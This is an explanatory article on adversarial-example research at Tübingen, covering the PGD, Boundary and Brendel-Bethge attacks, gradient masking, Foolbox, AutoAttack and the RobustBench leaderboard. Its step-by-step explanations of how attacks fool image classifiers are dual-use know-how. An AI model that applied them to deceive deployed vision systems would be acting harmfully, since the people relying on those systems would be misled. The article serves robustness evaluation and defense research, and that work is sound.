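# Adversarial robustness research in Tübingen, from Foolbox to RobustBench

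## Adversarial examples and the Tübingen groups that study them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a typical case in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. VGG-19, a widely used image network, correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat", but labels it "bus" after a small, deliberate change to the pixel values. People often see no difference between the two versions.

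Researchers have broken most of the many defenses proposed against adversarial examples, often soon after publication. Much of the field therefore works on how to test defenses properly. Groups in Tübingen, Germany, have built several of the standard tools for this. One group wrote Foolbox, a software library of attacks. Another developed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. With colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne and at Princeton, that group set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they withstand AutoAttack. Tübingen researchers also helped argue for testing with adaptive attacks, each designed to break a particular defense.

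The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The altered images also tended to fool other networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different images.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, and the weights have average size $m$, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This grows with the number of inputs, even though each value still moves by only $\varepsilon$. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has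 3,072 values, so with weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.031$, the total moves by almost 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.09, which is why ordinary noise does so little harm. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. Theorists are still working on how general the weakness is, and the title of one recent paper gives its result: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

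### What the attacker may do

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In their guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Brendel and Rauber, add the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label or a particular one. They argue that without a threat model, a defense is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture.

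The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed under a chosen distance. The two most common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The most common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Digital images usually store each color value of a pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 on the original scale. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

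*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses both this budget and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes. The two budgets allow quite different changes, so a model can do well under one distance and badly under the other. Within the ℓ2 budget, an attacker could move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Moving every value by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over that budget.

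Researchers don't expect real attackers to keep to such budgets. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited, but defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The budgets are also small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so researchers don't have to argue over whether the model made a mistake or the alteration changed the correct answer.

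A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. A model with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images labels 9,000 of them correctly, but for 4,000 of those some permitted change leads to an error.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on how a model handles every allowed change to an input, including the worst one. Random sampling makes average performance easy to estimate but reveals almost nothing about the worst case. Attackers don't choose changes at random, so a serious test can't either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, a failure that a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing.

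### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives little credence to the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
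2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from another random point.

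Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write steps 2 to 4 as a single update for the ℓ∞ case:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps the direction of each change and discards its size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back into the permitted set. For example, if a pixel's original value is 120 and the budget is eight levels, its permitted maximum is 128. With a step of two, a random start at 117 and a gradient that stays positive, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the attack sets it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Goodfellow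 and colleagues had earlier used a single step of size ε, which is faster but makes a weaker attack.

PGD can get stuck because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but much weaker evidence about a new defense that distorts the gradients.

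PGD is a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. The attack is score-based if the attacker sees a score for each class, and decision-based if the attacker sees only the chosen class. Brendel and colleagues add transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and attacks it, hoping the result also fools the real target. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial service. For testing a defense, though, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

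Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, if a defense rounds pixel values coarsely before classifying an image, most tiny changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

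They also listed signs that something is wrong: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more; a one-step attack beats PGD; or an attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.

Adversarial training has held up fairly well as a defense. It trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, so the attack adapts as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with their one-step attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and cut the error rate against that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD and framed training as a min-max problem, which means choosing weights that minimize the highest loss an attacker can cause. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense, they found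 no sign of masked gradients and measured 47% accuracy.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model, measuring the change and checking the label. A failed attack is inconclusive, because it looks the same whether the image is safe or the search was poor.

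Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 400 of them, robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a second attack succeeds on 50 of the remaining images, the bound drops to 45%. Further attacks can only lower it. A badly chosen step size or too few iterations leaves the bound too high, which makes the defense look more robust than it is.

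Croce and colleagues note that computing a network's robustness exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with a single layer, so no known method is fast in all cases. Exact methods also do not scale to large networks.

One can also approach the true value from below. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label of a given image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe a simple way to get one, interval bound propagation. It starts with the range that each pixel value may take, works out the range that each unit in the first layer could then produce, and continues layer by layer to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe. The trouble is that the ranges include combinations that no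 actual image could produce, and they widen as they pass through the network. Many images that are in fact safe get no certificate. The three quantities always stand in this order:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The gap between the certified lower bound on robustness and the upper bound found by attacks can be wide. Croce and colleagues observe that certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained to be certifiable. Training for certification narrows the gap but often lowers accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training usually gives better results both on clean images and under attack, but Melis and colleagues report that it also yields networks that are hard to certify. The lower bound therefore tends to be least informative for the defenses that look best under attack, and their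 reputation depends on the quality of the attacks.

### Who works on this in Tübingen

Two groups at the University of Tübingen did most of this research. Matthias Bethge is Professor for Computational Neuroscience and Machine Learning there and, according to Bethge Lab's *Bethgelab ❤️ ELLIS*, directs the Tübingen AI Center, which the university runs jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Matthias Hein holds the university's Bosch endowed chair in machine learning, according to the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein* page. The Bethge lab's interest came partly from neuroscience. Brendel and colleagues presented adversarial examples both as a security problem and as a clue to how machine vision differs from human vision.

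Wieland Brendel has worked at the university and the other institutes. According to the biography at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Brendel completed a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris in 2014, then joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher. Brendel became a team lead at the Tübingen AI Center in 2018 and started a group on robust machine learning in 2020. Brendel moved to the Max Planck institute as an independent group leader in May 2022, and has been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a separate AI research institute, since September 2023.

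These dates affect which institution should be credited. Foolbox and the 2017 work on decision-based attacks came out of Bethge's lab at the university. The 2019 guidelines were joint work with Google Brain and MIT, and they also list the university as an affiliation. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, is the only one of Brendel's papers on attacks that appeared after his move to the Max Planck institute.

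AutoAttack came from Hein's group at the University of Tübingen. Researchers at three universities built RobustBench: Francesco Croce and Hein at Tübingen; Maksym Andriushchenko, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL; and Vikash Sehwag, Mung Chiang and Prateek Mittal at Princeton. Andriushchenko was one link between the Tübingen and EPFL groups, having been Hein's master's student before starting a doctorate with Flammarion.

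By 2026 most of these people had moved on to other questions. Hein's group has stayed closest to adversarial robustness. On its University of Tübingen page, it still lists the topic as part of its mission and names itself as one of the maintainers of RobustBench. Its news list shows that it has shifted from studying plain image classifiers to systems that combine images and language, such as CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

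Croce finished a doctorate with Hein in 2023, joined Flammarion's laboratory at EPFL, and became an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland in October 2025. Croce's personal page describes current work on models that handle several kinds of data, including their resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Andriushchenko returned to Tübingen in September 2025 to build a group on AI safety and alignment, and has a second affiliation at the Max Planck institute (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, 2026). The group mainly studies autonomous agents built on language models. Flammarion remains at EPFL, which announced a promotion to associate professor and described research toward a scientific basis for language models (EPFL, 2026).

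Bethge's lab has moved furthest from its earlier subject. It now describes its topic as continual self-improvement, "agents that get better with use". One of its 2026 papers, *PostTrainBench*, tests whether AI agents can independently carry out the later stages of training a language model. Bethge and Andriushchenko both co-authored it.

Brendel's publications appear to have shifted away from adversarial robustness, although his group's description on ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Robust Machine Learning* page still puts adversarial machine learning first among the fields it draws on. ML Anthology's *Brendel, Wieland* page lists 74 entries up to ICLR 2026, some of them workshop and conference versions of the same paper. The seven with titles about adversarial attacks, defenses or robustness tests all date from 2018 to 2022, although 46 of the 74 entries are from 2023 or later. Titles are a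 crude measure, but the later ones suggest work on how models generalize beyond their training data, when they recover the true structure behind the data, and how their perception compares with that of humans.

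## Foolbox and the smallest perturbation that fools a model

Foolbox is a Python library for generating adversarial examples and comparing how well models withstand them. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, built it around one measure of robustness. Instead of fixing a perturbation budget and counting errors, a tester looks for the smallest change to each input that makes the model err, then averages the sizes of those changes:

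$$R = \langle \rho(x) \rangle_x, \qquad \rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\, d(x, x+\delta) \ \text{ such that the model errs on } x+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $d$ is the chosen distance, and the angle brackets stand for the average over inputs. The quantity $\rho(x)$ is the smallest adversarial perturbation for input $x$. A larger $R$ means a more robust model.

Like exact robust accuracy, $\rho(x)$ is impractical to compute exactly for a realistic network, because it depends on every possible change to the input. Rauber and colleagues call finding the true minimum "close to impossible in any practical setting". But any change that fools the model gives an upper bound on $\rho(x)$, so their solution is to run as many attacks as possible and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image.

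Suppose attack A needs changes of size 4 and 10 on two images, and attack B needs 7 and 6. Their averages are 7 and 6.5, but keeping the smaller change for each image gives 4 and 6, an average of 5.

### A failed attack that looked like robustness

A defense published a few months earlier shows why one attack isn't enough to test robustness. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) used an idea from how nerve cells process signals to train networks whose units were saturated, meaning pushed to the flat ends of their response curves. These networks resisted gradient-based attacks on MNIST very well, even though their training included no adversarial examples.

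Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained a small network of the same kind and attacked it with the standard one-step gradient attack. Its accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.6%, while the same attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 2.5%. The difference arose because every element of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack left those images unchanged.

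Brendel and Bethge made the units' response curves slightly less steep, only while computing the gradient, which restored the gradient and hardly changed the units' outputs. The resulting images reduced the original saturated network's accuracy to 1.7%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, but their replication is strong evidence that the reported robustness came from gradient masking.

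### Five images, two measures

If the smallest adversarial perturbations for five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255 under the ℓ∞ distance, their mean is 9.6. At the usual budget of 8/255, an attacker can fool the model on the first two images but not the other three, so robust accuracy is 3/5.

Both figures come from the same five numbers. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε:

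$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\rho(x_i) > \varepsilon\right]$$

Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at 1 and drops by 1/5 at each of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20. The area under this curve is 2 + 2.4 + 2.4 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 9.6, which is again the mean smallest perturbation. The two are always equal if images that the model already gets wrong count as zero.

Suppose an attack finds a perturbation of 10 instead of 5 for the second image. The mean rises to 10.6 and robust accuracy to 4/5, so the model looks better on both measures. If the attack had found 7, the mean would have risen to 10 and robust accuracy would have stayed at 3/5. Robust accuracy changes only when the attack's error pushes a perturbation past the budget, so it is less sensitive to a poor search but doesn't show how close the images are to that limit.

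The mean doesn't show how the values are spread. A model with a smallest perturbation of 9.6 on every image has the same mean as this one, but its robust accuracy is 100% at 8/255 and zero at 10/255. One very robust image can also raise the mean a lot. Replacing 20 with 200 raises it to 45.6 but leaves robust accuracy at 8/255 unchanged. Several of the lab's papers therefore report the median, here 9, which is roughly the budget at which half the images are misclassified. The median also stays finite when an attack finds no adversarial example for a few images.

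### The library

Foolbox separates an attack into parts that users can combine. The model is a wrapper that lets every attack request predictions and gradients in the same way, whichever software framework the network uses. The criterion defines success, such as any wrong label, one particular wrong label, or the correct class falling out of the top *k*. The distance measures the size of the perturbation, and the attack algorithm searches for a perturbation that meets the criterion. Foolbox also has a wrapper that combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so gradient-based attacks can work on a model without usable gradients.

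The first version of Foolbox had more than 15 attacks, which tune their own settings to find small perturbations. For example, the one-step attack computes the gradient once and then searches for the smallest step size that changes the label. More complicated attacks tune only some of their settings, to save time.

Because a better search for adversarial perturbations lowers the same model's robustness score, Rauber and colleagues asked users to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance. Version numbers have three parts, and only changes to the first two were supposed to affect benchmark results. But according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.3 fixed an attack named after the Adam optimizer that had not been using Adam. That fix could easily change a result, so it is safer to report all three parts.

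The 2017 design worked with many frameworks but was slow. In *Foolbox Native* (2020), Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues rewrote every attack to run directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and to process many images at once. They describe the result as the first library that is both fast and independent of the framework. Their paper gives no timings, but release 3.2.0 added a speed comparison of Foolbox 1, 2 and 3. Development has since slowed sharply. The newest release listed on Ecosyste.ms is 3.3.4, from early 2024, and the two before it date from 2022.

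### Two attacks that follow the decision boundary

The lab's Boundary Attack needs only the label the model chooses. It starts from random noise that the model already labels differently from the original image, and moves toward that image while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Most other attacks start at the original image and move away until the model makes a mistake.

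In each round, the attack first takes a random sideways step that keeps it at the same distance from the original. If the model is still wrong, the attack takes a small step toward the original, and keeps that step if the model is wrong there too. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps, and otherwise it lengthens them. It has converged when the steps toward the original shrink to almost zero.

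Brendel and colleagues compared it with three gradient-based attacks on five networks. One network was trained on MNIST, one on CIFAR-10, and three on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps toward the nearest class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a more elaborate iterative search. The scores are the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

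| Attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10 and second on the other four, which is impressive for an attack that uses so little information about the model. No attack came first on all five, which supports the advice to run several. The Boundary Attack was much slower, needing about 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

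The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's class probabilities and masks the second network's gradients. The one-step attack failed completely on distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their median squared size was 2.3 times that for the ordinary network, or about 1.5 times the length, so distillation may have helped a little there.

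In 2019 the lab combined this route with gradients. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, also starts from an image that the model gets wrong and first finds a point on the boundary between it and the original. There, the gradient of the difference between two class scores shows which way the boundary faces. The attack treats the boundary as locally flat and solves a small optimization problem for its next step $\delta$:

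$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x - \tilde{x} - \delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad b^{\top}\delta = c,\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r,\quad 0 \le \tilde{x}+\delta \le 1$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the current altered one. The first condition keeps the step on the estimated boundary, where $b$ is the gradient and $c$ corrects for drift. The second limits the step to a region where the flat approximation is good, and the third keeps pixel values valid. Within those limits, the attack gets as close to the original as it can.

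Following the boundary helps against some forms of gradient masking, because gradients are often more useful where the label changes than at the original image, where PGD starts. The main comparison covered six models and the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. (ℓ0 counts the changed pixels, and ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all changes.) The new attack found smaller perturbations with fewer queries than the leading gradient-based attacks of the time.

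### The measure in use

Schott, Rauber, Bethge and Brendel used the median smallest perturbation to test their own defense in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Their model learns what each digit looks like, then labels an image as the digit that could best have produced it. They attacked it under several distance measures with many methods, including a new one that exploited the structure of the defense.

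The problem in the five-image example also occurred in practice, in the comparison with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Under ℓ∞, one version of the new model had a larger median perturbation, but Mądry's network had higher robust accuracy at 0.3, the budget it was trained for. At a slightly larger budget, such as 0.35, the new model had higher robust accuracy. Mądry's network was also easier to fool than an undefended one when the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible.

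The lab then used the same measure in a competition, the Adversarial Vision Challenge, held at NeurIPS 2018. Some teams submitted models and others submitted attacks, and the organizers ran them against each other. A model's score was the median ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbations that the strongest attacks found. The competition followed the "many attacks" advice and gave attackers a reason to try hard. But the attacks had access only to the model's decisions and a limited number of queries, so the scores probably overstated the true smallest perturbations by a fair amount.

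### Testing the attacks themselves

The smallest perturbation found depends on how well the attack searches, so the attacks need testing too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original code. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. The benchmark treated the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image as the best known result, then scored each implementation by how close its robust-accuracy curve came to the curve for those best results.

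For the five images, the best known curve reaches zero at 20 and has an area of 9.6. The curve for the attack that found 10 instead of 5 has an area of 10.6, so the attack scores (20 − 10.6)/(20 − 9.6), or about 90%. An attack that found all five minima would score 100%.

No implementation reached 100% on average, and scores varied widely between versions of the same attack. APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, scored 90.9% under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 in its original code but 26% in the ART library. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, however, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library's APGD, which used a different loss by default, scored 97%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude that testers should check an implementation carefully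 before relying on it.

Foolbox did well for several attacks, but its version of the Brendel-Bethge attack was among the worst, scoring 30.9% under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. This score is probably a poor measure of the method, because on four of the five models the attack computed between zero and two gradients per image and apparently never ran properly. On the undefended model, it was counted as successful on 5.4% of images, about the share that the model misclassifies without an attack. It did run on the fifth model, where it scored 78.5% under ℓ2 and 90.7% under ℓ∞. The failed runs could easily be mistaken for evidence of a weak attack, just as a failed attack was mistaken for evidence of a strong model in the saturated-network case.

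Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned the 2017 advice into a procedure. Their algorithm divides a fixed number of queries among seven minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation directly. At each step it chooses the addition that brings the most improvement per query. They built ensembles this way on 17 defended models and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others.

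With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. Some of the margins are tiny, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines. There is little reason to switch from AutoAttack for a single ℓ∞ budget. At RobustBench's usual ℓ∞ budgets, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was better by 0.2 percentage points on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, averaging at most about 6,700 per image on any of the models.

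The case for measuring the whole curve is stronger. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Their own ensembles, however, draw only on gradient-based attacks, so they warn that the ensembles cannot faithfully test defenses that mask gradients. Testing a network like the saturated one would still require adding a gradient-free attack such as the Boundary Attack.

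## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one fixed test for every model

Running many attacks helps only if each one runs well, and that depends on settings such as the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed badly chosen settings for many of the inflated scores in papers on defenses. Even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines had overestimated the robustness of their defenses. Croce and Hein concluded that the field needed a test that would work on new defenses without tuning, so they built AutoAttack. They proposed it as the minimum test for every new defense, without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack.

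### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running it longer adds little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore the permitted range and shrinks them when progress stalls.

The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its range to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these holds:

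- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, APGD resumes from the altered image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the step size starts at 16/255 and drops to 8/255 if only 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss.

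Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models where it lost had masked gradients. The average gain was small, though. APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the PGD version that most often did best. Switching APGD to a different loss made a much larger difference, lowering the average to 48.5%.

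### A loss that ignores scale

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy turns the logits into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct class. Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 98.2%, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is 0.982 − 1, or about −0.018, which is small but usable.

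Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but the probability of the correct class then differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A computer rounds this difference to zero, so the gradient vanishes.

Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here $c$ is the logit of the correct class, $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, the loss is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. For 1,000, 600 and 200, it is −400/800, which is also −0.5. The loss turns positive once the model makes a mistake. If an attack lowers the correct class's logit from 10 to 5, the loss becomes (6 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 0.25.

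A CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues had this scaling problem. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. APGD with a version of the DLR loss lowered it to 41.2%.

### Four attacks that fail in different ways

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every model:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** runs once, for 100 iterations.
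- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** pushes the image toward one particular wrong class at a time, and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB**, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation, as many Foolbox attacks do. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward it.
- **Square Attack** is a score-based black-box attack. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

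An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. The table gives results in percent for five models. Two are adversarially trained networks by Mądry and colleagues, and the other three are defenses by Pang and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
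|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

An attack that works well on one model can fail almost completely on another. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, finishing less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model. Each of the other three attacks was at least 59 points behind on some model. Combining attacks also helps when they perform about equally well, because they often fool the model on different images.

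Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it was the best attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST models. Athalye and colleagues had listed a black-box attack beating white-box ones as a warning sign, so gradients seem to be a poor guide for attacks even on Mądry and colleagues' well-tested MNIST network.

### What the test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result obtained with a version of PGD that used 180 restarts. A variant for models with random components also lowered the scores of all nine randomized defenses tested.

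These corrections changed which defenses looked best. Zhang and Xu had claimed 68.7% for their defense, compared with 47.0% for the older network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the older network scored more than 7 points higher than Zhang and Xu's.

The drops are solid evidence against the original claims because AutoAttack found adversarial examples, although some papers had used only part of the test set. The drops don't show how close AutoAttack gets to the true robust accuracy, but certificates can limit the possible gap for a few models. One MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. However, the network's designers had trained it to be certifiable, and most defenses have no certificate for comparison.

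### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. Besides its two CIFAR-10 rankings, it has one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and one for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Separate rankings compare models by average accuracy on images with common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

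Anyone can submit a model that comes with a public paper. The maintainers rerun AutoAttack themselves and mark a score as unverified if they don't have the model's weights. Croce and colleagues also set three restrictions, meant to keep out defenses that make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust:

- **The model must have usable gradients.** If the gradient is zero, testers need either a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or a substitute gradient, which is hard to standardize.
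- **The model must not use randomness.** A randomized model can label the same image differently from one run to the next, so the usual definition of robust accuracy no longer applies. The randomness also makes gradient estimates noisier.
- **The model must not run an optimization loop at test time.** Some defenses solve an optimization problem for each image, and computing gradients through all those steps is very difficult or expensive.

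These rules make sense for a leaderboard, but they exclude the defenses that are hardest to test. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could bias the ranking, and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear for those defenses.

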